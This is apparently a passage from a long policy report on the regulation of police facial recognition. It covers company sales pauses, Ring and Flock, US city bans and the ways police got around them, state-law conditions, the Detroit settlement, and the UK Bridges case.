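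The ban's main gap is federal agencies, because it names only state and local police. Microsoft's list of approved government uses includes finding missing people, responding to life-threatening emergencies, and helping officials prosecute or defend a suspect whom police have already caught. Only Microsoft enforces the rules. Under its code of conduct, customers who break them may lose access at the company's "sole discretion", and the company can change the code at any time.

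### Ring, the police and a lost dog

Amazon also owns Ring, which sells doorbell cameras, and Ring's policy on police requests has changed more than once. For years police could post requests for footage in Ring's neighborhood app. Ring closed that tool in January 2024, after long criticism from civil liberties groups. Officers could still get video by asking the owner, with a warrant, or in some emergencies.

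Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, returned as chief executive in 2025, and the company brought the requests back that year under the name Community Requests. Ring did not need anyone's permission to reverse its 2024 concession. Officers send the requests through software from Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras.

In October 2025 Ring announced a second route for these requests, through Flock Safety, the largest US seller of license plate readers. In February 2026 it ran a Super Bowl ad for a different feature, Search Party. An owner uploads a photo of a lost dog, and participating neighbors' cameras search their footage for it. Many viewers concluded that the same network could be used to search for people.

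Ring and Flock called off their planned link soon afterward. Gioino (2026) obtained statements from both companies for *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*. Ring said the work would need "significantly more time and resources than anticipated" and did not cite privacy as a reason. The link had never gone live, and the companies had exchanged no videos. Flock said it had not known the advertisement was coming.

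Ring kept Search Party despite public objections. Siminoff blamed a misunderstanding, stressed that sharing footage was voluntary and called the feature "a very good-for-the-world thing". Ring also kept Community Requests. It gave up a future connection to Flock, a company that was becoming a political liability as dozens of cities ended their contracts with it.

### Flock's new defaults

Flock's concessions affect many more people. Its more than 120,000 cameras scan over 20 billion vehicles a month, according to a letter from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, quoted in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026). The article also cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found more than 50 officers had been accused, charged or convicted of misusing license plate readers, some to track former partners.

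In August 2026 Flock cut the default time it stores license plate records from 30 days to seven. It also began requiring every customer to use its software for detecting misuse, according to Flock Safety's *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. Officers must now enter a case code before searching stored data. Previously they typed a reason into an open text field, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026).

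A shorter retention limit protects people even from an officer with a password, since nobody can search deleted records. But seven days is only the default. Tsui (2026) pointed out in *Flock Cameras Will Now Keep Your Car's Photos For 7 Days* that police agencies can still choose 30 days or longer. Flock can also undo the cut for everyone, while drivers have no say. An agency cannot drop the compulsory checks by itself, but Flock can drop them for all its customers.

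The case code should make a false reason easier to catch, if somebody compares the code with a real case. That check matters because Flock's search filters stop only officers who enter their true purpose. The company told the city of Santa Cruz that its system had unintentionally let agencies outside California search the city's records, in violation of state law. To prevent a repeat, Flock switched off national searching for California agencies and added the filters, which block searches that mention immigration or the border police.

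### Speed, reach and rivals

Companies acted more slowly than their June 2020 pauses suggest. The ACLU (2020) had exposed Amazon's sales to police two years earlier and had campaigned against them since. The protests then won a pause within about two weeks. That speed is a point in favor of company pauses, but the protests might not have worked as fast without the earlier campaign.

The better argument for the pauses is their reach. From June 10, Amazon's halt applied in every state, including those whose legislatures had no interest in the subject, which no city council could have achieved. Amazon's and Microsoft's pauses have also lasted more than six years, twice as long as California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras. Inertia probably helps explain this, since California's ban ended because legislators failed to act, while Amazon's pause has had no expiry date since 2021 and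 continues for as long as the company does nothing. Neither pause is a lasting rule, however, because either company can end its own.

Supporters also hoped the pauses would push Congress to act, as The Next Web's *Microsoft's pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) argued. Three months later, Congress was still largely silent and a bill to halt federal use of the technology had gained little support, according to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* (2020). New America also noted that tech companies had until recently lobbied hard against bans. Microsoft's condition remained unmet in June 2026. The pauses may even have taken some pressure off Congress, though there is no good way to test that. Some advocacy groups had called Amazon's halt a "public relations stunt" from the start, according to Thorbecke's *Advocacy groups call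 Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (2020).

Enforcement is weak because a person whom police wrongly arrest after a face match cannot sue Amazon for breaking a promise it made in a blog post. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat a broken public promise as deception, but a company can avoid that by changing the promise before breaking it.

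The most damaging objection is that the three companies did not supply most police forces. Smith conceded at the time that the pauses would work less well if others did not join, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*. Specialist suppliers such as NEC and Idemia kept selling, as did Clearview AI, which built its database from social media photos. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match by software from a contractor, DataWorks Plus, which used algorithms from NEC and another specialist, Rank One. The department kept using the software after Detroit's police chief acknowledged that it usually misidentified people.

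## City bans on police facial recognition

When some companies paused sales of facial recognition software to police in 2020, police could still buy it from others. A city ban applies whichever company makes the software, but it covers only that city's employees. Officers can still ask an outside agency or private group to run a search, and in several cities they have.

### San Francisco and the cities that followed

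San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019. The Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1, and the ban covered 53 departments but not the airport or the port, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. The ban was part of an ordinance that requires departments to get approval before they acquire surveillance technology. Six other places in Northern California had recently tightened their rules on such technology without banning facial recognition, and there was little local opposition to going further, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019).

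Somerville, Massachusetts, was the second U.S. city to pass a ban. The vote was unanimous, and the ban lets residents sue for damages, according to Biometric Update's *Somerville second U.S. city to ban public biometric facial recognition*. Roughly 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020, and five more followed in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*.

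The protests after George Floyd's murder sped up some of these votes. Austin, Texas, adopted its ban in June 2020 in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. An activist there told the *Washington Post* that local groups had discussed such reforms for years (MacMillan, 2024).

In Boston, two councillors introduced a ban almost three weeks before George Floyd died, and the council passed it on June 24, 2020. The ban changed little for the police. Their commissioner testified that the department did not use facial recognition because it was not reliable enough, according to the Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020). Police representatives mainly wanted to be sure they could keep BriefCam, a video-search program, with its face functions switched off.

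Then the wave stopped. Biometric Update counted no new bans in 2022 or 2023, although Anchorage passed its ban in 2023.

### What a ban has to forbid

Police can run face-matching software themselves, ask someone else to run it, or receive a match they never requested. A ban on buying and using the software covers only the first. When the EFF compared 17 local bans about three years after San Francisco's vote, it pointed out that many smaller departments never had the software. They rely on the FBI, state agencies and "fusion centers", offices where federal, state and local police pool information.

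| | San Francisco | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Police run the software | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Police ask others to run it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Police receive a match they did not request | Allowed if inadvertent and logged in an annual report | Allowed as evidence about a specific crime |
| Who can sue | People affected, if the city does not correct the violation within 30 days of notice | Anyone |

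The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition on city software or devices, or "any information obtained from" it. The ban on such information prevents a detective from sending a photo to another town's police for a match. But a department does not break the ban by inadvertently receiving or using a match if it did not request the match and reports it.

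Boston's ordinance forbids agreements with third parties to obtain or use face surveillance, but it lets police use evidence from someone else's system if that evidence was "not generated by or at the request of Boston or any Boston ...". The committee added that condition after the public hearing. Under the original draft, detectives could have asked the state police for a match and then used it.

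Neither city fully deals with matches that police receive without requesting them. Police can send a suspect's photo to every agency in the region without mentioning facial recognition, and one of those agencies may run a facial recognition search on it. The EFF opposes any exception for such results and found that 12 of the 17 bans have none. Berkeley, California, generally requires employees to destroy a match they receive by accident and to log the incident.

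The two cities also differ in how residents can enforce the ban. In Boston any person can go to court, and a winning plaintiff recovers legal fees. San Francisco weakened its enforcement provision five months after the ban took effect. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) requires someone affected by a violation to notify the city first, and allows a lawsuit only if the department has not corrected the problem within 30 days. This suits a continuing practice, such as a department keeping software it should not have, but is less useful against a single search, which is over before anyone outside the police hears of it.

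The same amendment allowed departments to own phones and software with built-in face recognition, if they cannot remove the feature and do not use it. Boston bars illegally obtained matches from proceedings under the city's jurisdiction, but the rule does little for criminal defendants, because Massachusetts tries their cases in state courts.

### The Markup's review of 17 bans

In early 2021 The Markup, a nonprofit news site that investigates technology, examined 17 bans to see how much they prevented, reading official documents and interviewing local officials. In six of the cities, officials told its reporters or had said publicly that police could still get information from facial recognition through others, according to *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. The six were Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda in California, Madison in Wisconsin, and Northampton and Easthampton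 in Massachusetts.

Pittsburgh's exception was among the broadest, leaving out databases and programs "regulated, operated, maintained, and published by another government entity". Ricky Burgess, a council member, voted for the ban under protest and told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." Alameda has similar language. An assistant city manager had testified that Alameda could use the FBI's software during a crime spree, since the city would not be paying for it or directly seeking it.

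Police in different cities gave different accounts of which outside facial recognition results they could use. A Madison spokesman said officers could use facial recognition supplied by businesses. Easthampton's spokesman said police could use results from another law enforcement agency but not from a business. Northampton's chief, Jody Kasper, thought both were permitted.

Chad Marlow of the ACLU disputed Kasper's reading. The City of Northampton (2019) had forbidden officials to spend any city resources on obtaining face surveillance, and Marlow argued that an officer's time is a resource. Nobody had asked a court to decide, and officers will follow the police chief's interpretation until a court rules.

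The review established what officials believed they could do but did not count searches, so officers in the six cities may have used the loopholes often or not at all. More than six cities probably had a workaround, since the review counted only those where an official acknowledged one. It did not count San Francisco or Austin, although officers in both cities had searches run elsewhere.

### Searches run by neighboring agencies

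The first public case involving San Francisco's ban came in September 2020. Police had sent other agencies a bulletin with a photo of a man suspected of illegally firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a joint federal, state and local office, ran the photo through its software and sent back a name. San Francisco police said several officers had already recognized the man, and told The Markup that they would not be able to use such identifications in the future. The center's director said that the city's ban did not bind it and that it ran a face search for every request to identify someone.

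In May 2024 MacMillan reported that San Francisco officers had explicitly asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban. Two officers had sent requests to a fusion center in 2020 and 2021, and one of them had also asked the police in neighboring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A department spokesman said the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorized them. The city did not penalize the department, and the spokesman would not say whether anyone had been disciplined.

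Austin's council tried to keep its police from getting facial recognition results through other agencies. Its resolution covers "information obtained" from facial recognition as well as the software, and even an emergency exception needs the city manager's approval. Austin police still received the results of at least 13 searches from Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away whose department used Clearview AI. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers asked for a search by email at least six times. In at least seven other cases, Leander police sent results without a clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared that officer's name with each other.

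Austin said that nobody had authorized the searches and that it would review them. The resolution already covered both the requests and the results, so better drafting would hardly have helped. Austin lacked a way for outsiders to notice a violation. Police seldom mention face searches in their reports, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about them, so defendants, who have the best reason to enforce a ban, usually do not know when police have broken it. MacMillan learned of the Austin searches from public records requests and confidential sources. The San Francisco requests came to light more easily because the city's ordinance requires the police to list their use of surveillance technology in an annual report.

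The bans seem to have greatly reduced searching but did not end it. There were five known requests in San Francisco and 13 known results in Austin, compared with nearly 30,000 searches by Los Angeles police, who had no such ban. The true figures for San Francisco and Austin may be higher. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said police commonly sent out "be on the lookout" fliers that other agencies might run through their own software. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

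San Francisco voters may have opened another gap in March 2024, when they approved Proposition E, which loosened several limits on the police. It allows police drones equipped with facial recognition, according to SFist (2024), but the amended code is less clear. The code can exempt police drones and public safety cameras from the whole chapter that contains the ban, yet the ban applies "notwithstanding" everything else in that chapter, so it is arguable whether the ban still covers them.

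Even so, the San Francisco ban has been binding for more than seven years, and the police department has investigated its own officers for breaking it. It comes close to being a lasting rule. The main doubts are about the drones and whether Boudin was right about the fliers.

### Virginia's reversal

Virginia's legislature approved a near-total ban on local police use of facial recognition in 2021 and replaced it the following year, after the companies that sell the software took a larger part in the debate. The 2021 process limited developers' input, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. State Senator Scott Surovell said their lobbyists came prepared in 2022. Former Delegate Lashrecse Aird, who had led the effort for the ban, said the companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans across the country.

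Since July 1, 2022, local police in Virginia have been able to use facial recognition software to search for anyone they reasonably suspect of involvement in a crime. They can also use it to identify witnesses, victims and unidentified bodies, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. The software must have scored at least 98 percent accuracy in a test by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, with little variation between demographic groups. Police cannot use a match as probable cause for a warrant, and misuse can be a misdemeanor.

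Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Clearview AI, Idemia and Motorola Solutions, called these "the nation's most stringent set of rules". They have more force than many police policies because an officer who breaks them can face a criminal charge. But the accuracy requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a federal test cannot show how the software performs on a particular department's blurred stills or whether a detective will choose the wrong face from a list of candidates. Reasonable suspicion is also a low standard, and critics wanted a warrant requirement.

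Virginia replaced its ban with a weaker rule but kept the prohibition on live facial recognition, in which software identifies people on a running camera feed. Its rules on live use are still stricter than those of most states.

### New Orleans bans the technology and brings it back

New Orleans officials had denied for years that the police used facial recognition. In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, reported that detectives were getting facial recognition searches through the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. Emails then showed an established system for sending the requests. Police Superintendent Shaun Ferguson told the city council, "I had no idea we even had access to this". In December the council voted 6 to 1 for a ban, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* (2020).

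Councilman Jason Williams had drafted a much broader ordinance with Eye on Surveillance, a local campaign group. It would have required approval and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system. The council dropped most of his draft and banned four technologies: facial recognition, predictive policing, software that tracks people by traits such as clothing, and cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to collect data from phones.

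The ban was stricter than Boston's about outside evidence. Police could not use a match that someone had generated "with the knowledge of" a city official, even if no official had requested it.

The ban lasted less than 19 months. Homicide reports rose 67 percent over two years compared with the previous two. Mayor LaToya Cantrell, the police and the NOLA Coalition, a partnership of more than a hundred local businesses and groups, asked the council to reverse itself. Williams, who had since become district attorney, told the council that the technology "could be an amazing tool". On July 21, 2022 the council lifted the bans by 4 votes to 2, with one opponent absent, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). The ACLU of Louisiana said that the sponsors and the police had both admitted they had no evidence that the change would reduce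 violence.

Two weeks later the three members who had opposed the repeal won unanimous approval for some limits. They had wanted a judge or magistrate to approve each search, but the council removed that requirement after the criminal court's judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The final version required quarterly reports on every request and barred the use of facial recognition to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults.

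Those reports are the best local evidence on whether the ban had hindered the police. From October 2022 to July 2023 detectives made 15 requests, and the state's examiners ran 13 of them. Verite News reported that the software suggested an identity in five cases. Two matches were wrong, and in a third case police arrested a man other than the one suggested. The other two cases were still open, and no match had led to an arrest. By May 2025 the official system had contributed to one arrest.

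A consultant counted arrests rather than offenses in one city over nine months and did not compare it with a similar city that had kept its ban, so the figures do not measure the ban's effect on crime. They do show that detectives gained very little from the system they had told the council they needed.

### Live alerts from a private camera network

The reports to the council covered a handful of searches and left out a far more powerful system that some officers were using. Project NOLA, a nonprofit that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009, gathers video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private property. In early 2023 it began adding cameras that compare passing faces with a watch list, and it now has about 200 of them. When the software found a match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones.

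The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) disclosed the alerts that May. The 2022 rules allowed searches only for specific suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send a still image to a state center, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The alerts bypassed all of these requirements. Project NOLA claimed that its cameras had helped in at least 34 arrests, a figure that outsiders cannot verify. The police reported none of these cases to the council, and at least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges.

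Williams, the district attorney, compared Lagarde to a neighbor who looks out of a window, sees a crime and calls the police. The comparison doesn't fit police records, which show that officers often went to Lagarde for help. In one case, a detective investigating a stolen phone gave Project NOLA stills of the suspect. Project NOLA found a likely name, put the man on its watch list and alerted police when a camera recognized him days later. The 2020 ban would probably have covered even the unrequested alerts, because officers who installed the app knew that Project NOLA was scanning faces.

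Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick, Ferguson's successor, paused the alerts on April 8, 2025, about two months after *The Washington Post* began asking for records. The app stopped sending them, but Project NOLA's staff still passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. In December Lagarde called these tips "unsolicited," according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

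City emails suggest that some requests continued too, with officers still sending photos to Project NOLA in November 2025, according to the ACLU's *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026). When a privacy researcher complained, the police department answered that sending a photo did not count as a "use" of facial recognition. The wording of California's body-camera ban ruled out that defense. Stanley presumes that the practice has continued since, but the emails end in November.

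The council has neither approved the system nor shut it down. Two members proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would have authorized live recognition through Project NOLA (Agaro, *Project Dystopia*, 2025). One of them, Oliver Thomas, withdrew it in August. His mayoral campaign said it needed more study, including of a new state law on immigration enforcement (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Kirkpatrick would prefer a city-run network. The ACLU of Louisiana's advocacy director replied that no ordinance could stop state or federal officials from taking over such a network.

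New Orleans replaced its 2020 ban on police facial recognition with a weaker rule, which is formally in place but not followed.

### Do crime and lobbying explain the reversals?

Rising crime and corporate lobbying, the usual explanations for the retreat, do not fully account for it. Crime clearly mattered in New Orleans, and lobbying in Virginia. But violent crime rose in most large American cities in those years, and the bans in San Francisco and Austin survived. Lobbying does not always work either. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying Portland, Oregon, where it had never lobbied before, and banks and other businesses asked for exemptions. In September 2020 the council still banned facial recognition for the police and for private businesses open to the public, with an exception only for uses that another law requires.

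Part of the difference is what police stood to lose. Boston's department said it was not using facial recognition, while New Orleans detectives had a working arrangement with the state and abruptly lost it. The mayor, the district attorney and a large business coalition also supported the detectives. In Virginia, one bill could reopen every local police department in the state to the industry, a much bigger market than any single city. This fits Priscilla Regan's point about organized interests.

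The San Francisco and Boston bans have no sunset clause, so they stay in force until a majority votes to repeal them. Rising crime seems to have done more to prevent new bans than to remove old ones. In West Lafayette, Indiana, officials rejected a ban twice in six months, citing the technology's value in investigations. A sponsor blamed worries about low police morale.

Workarounds may also have helped the bans survive, since officers who can email a neighboring department to request a search have less reason to demand repeal. This is difficult to test because the secrecy that makes workarounds possible also hides how often police use them.

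Crime alone does not seem to explain the New Orleans repeal, because falling crime did not revive interest in a ban. By May 2025 violent crime there was at historic lows, yet the police were asking for wider powers. Officials cited recent events, above all the New Year's Day attack that killed 14 people on Bourbon Street. An independent review of that attack recommended several new tools, including drones, but not facial recognition.

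### How many bans are left

In the latest full count, from May 2024, the Security Industry Association listed 21 cities or counties, plus Vermont, that had voted to prohibit police use of facial recognition. The association lobbies for companies that sell the software, but it does not seem to have undercounted the bans, because the EFF, which campaigns for bans, had listed only 17 about two years earlier.

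Other totals differ mainly in what they include. Biometric Update's figures add up to about 23 cities by the end of 2021, including New Orleans, which later repealed its ban. The EFF listed only municipalities and counties, while Reuters reached about two dozen by including states and laws that restrict the technology without banning it. Some lists count Vermont as having a ban, even though it has allowed searches in child sex crime investigations since 2021.

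In May 2025 *The Washington Post*, citing the same trade group, reported that four states and at least 19 cities in nine other states had rules against live or automated identification. That category includes Virginia, where police can run ordinary searches, so the figures do not show a fall from 21 cities to 19.

Syracuse, New York, banned biometric surveillance and revoked its contract for Flock license plate readers in March 2026, according to Tonski (2026). If no other city has added or dropped a ban since May 2024, 22 cities and the state of Vermont have bans.

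Elsewhere the debate has moved toward private companies or stalled. In March 2026, New York City's council held a hearing on two bills backed by the Ban the Scan campaign, according to *Council Members, Advocates Rally Against Facial Recognition Before City Council Considers Bans* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group S.T.O.P. By August the concern was face and voice scans in the city's businesses and homes, according to Guerrero's *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (2026). In September a committee of the Maui County Council in Hawaii voted 7 to 1 for safeguards on license plate readers but postponed a bill on facial recognition, which the Maui police had not yet deployed, according to Maui Now's *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill* (2026).

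## State and European laws that set conditions on facial recognition

Most states that regulate police facial recognition allow it under certain conditions. They may require a judge's approval, for example, or limit searches to investigations of serious crimes. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group that favors such laws, counted 15 states with limits on police use at the end of 2024, up from 12 in 2022 (*Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, 2025). A year later, the Security Industry Association counted 13 in its *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). The gap probably reflects different definitions rather than repeals, since Laperruque included New Jersey, where a court made the rule.

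These were the main conditions at the start of 2025:

| Condition | States |
|---|---|
| Warrant, court order or probable cause before a search | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
| Serious crimes only | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
| Notice to the defendant | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
| No arrest on a match alone | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |
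| Accuracy testing | Colorado, Virginia, Washington |

Laperruque does not list Washington under testing, but its statute has a testing rule.

### Warrants and serious crimes

Only Montana and Utah require a warrant for an ordinary facial recognition search, and both make exceptions for emergencies. Massachusetts requires a court order, which a judge can grant on the lower standard that the result would be relevant to a criminal investigation. In Maine, police need probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in an image committed a serious crime, but they do not need a judge's approval.

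Maine instead bars detectives from running searches themselves. Under the Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021), they must send their requests to the state's Bureau of Motor Vehicles, or through the State Police to the FBI or another state's licensing agency. The bureau and the State Police log each request, and the public can see the date, the officer's name, the offense, and the race and sex of the person under investigation. The law also forbids agreements with third parties to get around it. But police can use a match from someone else's search if it relates to a specific crime, so detectives may still receive matches volunteered by a private company or another state's police.

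Laperruque argues that a warrant rule barely hinders honest investigators, because police mostly want to identify someone a camera recorded committing a crime, and the picture itself supplies probable cause. The rule does stop officers from cataloging the people at a protest or a mosque. But it does little for a person whom the software confuses with the culprit, because the judge approves the search based on the picture, before anyone knows whose name the search will produce.

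Montana allows searches for witnesses as well as suspects, and Laperruque worries that one assault at a large protest could become a pretext for identifying dozens of bystanders. The state does prohibit "continuous" facial recognition, according to the National Law Review's *Montana Passes Law Regulating Facial Recognition Use by Police*. Utah exempts airports, courthouses, public schools and some other places from its warrant rule, which seems to permit scanning crowds there. Nobody had documented American police scanning crowds when Laperruque wrote, but *The Washington Post* disclosed the New Orleans alerts four months later.

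The Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* (2020) requires agencies to get a warrant before identifying people live or tracking someone's movements over time, except in emergencies and missing-person cases. Agencies don't need a warrant for an ordinary search of a still image.

A rule that limits facial recognition to serious crimes is easier to check than one that requires a certain level of suspicion, because the offense appears on the request. Maine's limit covers every state crime punishable by a year or more in prison, along with some lesser offenses. Maryland's 2024 law lists the qualifying crimes and does not require a warrant, according to ID Tech Wire's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025).

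### Notice, arrests and testing

Violations in Austin and San Francisco stayed hidden for years partly because defendants did not know that police had run a search. Five states now require notice to defendants. In New Jersey the rule came from a 2023 appeals court decision, *State v. Arteaga*, which held that defendants need this information for a fair trial. It could help the defense to know that the photo was blurred or edited, or that the search returned other candidates. In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court went further in *State v. Miles*, ruling that prosecutors must disclose any use of facial recognition and explain its role in the investigation, according to EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*. Notice still goes only to people who are charged, so someone whom police question and release may never learn of the match.

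Seven states prohibit arrests based on a facial recognition match alone. This is the most common condition and probably the weakest, since an officer can satisfy it with one more piece of evidence, however poor. That evidence is often a witness picking the same face from a photo lineup. The software returned that face because it resembled the culprit's, so the witness is likely to find it familiar.

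Virginia relies on a federal laboratory score to judge facial recognition software. Washington requires agencies to test the software in the conditions in which they will use it, if it will affect decisions with legal consequences. Washington also requires suppliers to allow independent tests. If these tests find unfair differences in performance between groups, the supplier has ninety days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce them.

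### Amendments and compliance

Most known amendments to these laws make them stricter. Utah began with a serious-crime limit and added its warrant rule in 2024. Maine's legislature had not amended its law as of October 2025, nor had Washington's as of September 2023.

Compliance is harder to judge. Washington agencies must publish an accountability report, hold at least three community meetings before they start using facial recognition, and update the report every two years. Judges must report each January on any surveillance warrants they granted or refused. Along with Maine's logs, these reports would give an auditor plenty of evidence, but in late 2025 the Security Industry Association still called all such laws "relatively new and untested". Maine's and Washington's laws reached five years in force in 2026. If the association is right, nobody has yet applied them in a dispute, which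 is the remaining condition for a lasting rule.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Michigan is not among the fifteen states, and Detroit's strictest conditions came from a lawsuit. In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store downtown. Police ran a still from the store's video through facial recognition, which suggested Robert Williams as a match. An employee who was not there during the theft then picked Williams from six photos, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. Police arrested Williams in January 2020.

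By then, Detroit already had a policy, from September 2019, that treated a match as a lead that could never be the sole basis for an arrest and limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions (Michigan Public, 2019). The Detroit Police Department later concluded in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a presentation on the case, that the policy "would have prevented this incident". That is fair to an extent, because the policy no longer permitted searches for shoplifting.

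But in February 2023 officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking, a crime the policy covered. Facial recognition had suggested her, and the victim had then picked her photo from a lineup, so police had not relied on the match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after the victim failed to appear in court. Days after Woodruff sued, Police Chief James White barred officers from putting photos found by facial recognition into lineups and required two captains to review arrest warrants in cases that used the technology, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

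Williams's own lawsuit, which the ACLU and University of Michigan law students had brought in April 2021, made those changes harder to undo. Detroit paid $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the rest of the terms. They deal directly with the way both arrests happened:

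- Police cannot arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, on the strength of a match and a lineup together. They need other reliable evidence.
- They cannot hold a lineup at all unless something besides the match points to the suspect. The lineup cannot include a photo from the search, and officers cannot tell the witness that they used facial recognition.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match. Their report must describe flaws in the image and say how many other photos of the same person were in the database. A match deserves less trust if the software passed over several of them.
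- In any case with charges, prosecutors receive that report.

The police directive also forbids live use, mobile use, and searches to check immigration status, and it makes dismissal the penalty for violations.

Searches by Detroit police have since fallen from 115 in 2020 to nine in 2025, BridgeDetroit reported. The 2025 total was 91 percent lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department attributes the drop to the stricter rules. It also stopped paying for its own software in 2022, but that seems a less likely cause because officers continued to search at a high rate the following year. They can still ask the Michigan State Police to run searches, and the department says it counts those in its monthly reports.

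The drop suggests that detectives had often been running searches without the independent evidence they now need, but it does not show how many wrongful arrests the rules have prevented. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, and all nine were for Black males. The settlement also required an audit of arrests that followed face matches between 2017 and August 2023. The department said in 2026 that it had finished the audit but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

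For four years from June 28, 2024, the court can enforce Detroit's settlement and the city cannot weaken the new protections. After that, the police department can ask its civilian board to loosen them. It is therefore too early to judge the rules, which could lose their court protection a year before their fifth anniversary.

Even a case with a sympathetic victim may not lead to a rule. A judge dismissed Woodruff's suit, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). The Detroit settlement binds only that city, although other Michigan police departments can use the same state system.

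### Bridges v South Wales Police

A court set Britain's first conditions on facial recognition. South Wales Police had been testing cameras that compared passersby with a watch list. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, was in range of the cameras while Christmas shopping in 2017 and at a protest the next year. He sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty.

On August 11, 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled unanimously that the trial had been unlawful. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) explains that the judges thought the intrusion on Bridges's privacy was proportionate, but objected that no clear rules governed who could go on a watch list or where the cameras could operate, which left too much to individual officers. They also found that the force had not done as much as equality law required to check its software for racial and sex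 bias.

South Wales Police did not appeal the ruling and still uses facial recognition. Xavier Tracol, a lawyer at the EU's criminal justice agency, sees this as a sign that the ruling has not been followed. That seems too harsh, since the court objected to the lack of rules but did not forbid the cameras. Police forces could comply by writing better policies, and they did so.

Live facial recognition then spread without an act of Parliament that specifically authorized it. A member of the House of Lords complained in January 2026 of a "legislative void", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led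 to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. London's police reported that crime in the area fell 10.5 percent from the year before, but without a similar area for comparison, the figure cannot show that the cameras caused the drop.

Home Office documents describe plans to extend live facial recognition to civil immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in official records could cause cameras to flag the wrong people.

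The government now wants a statute on facial recognition. It consulted the public between December 2025 and February 2026 and published its response on November 4. The proposed law would allow police to use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. A new watchdog would monitor police forces and could ask a court to stop any force that broke the rules. Police would also have to follow a statutory code of practice, and businesses would get a separate code.

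William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he noted that the government had not said how it would measure necessity and proportionality, which protections would be in the act and which in the code, or whether the watchdog would have enough money. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the rules, had not reached Parliament by November 17. On November 25, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation of police technology, including live facial recognition.

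### The EU AI Act

The European Union set its conditions in the AI Act of 2024, a general law on artificial intelligence. Lawmakers considered a complete ban on live recognition by police in public places, but settled on what Tracol calls a partial ban with many broad exceptions.

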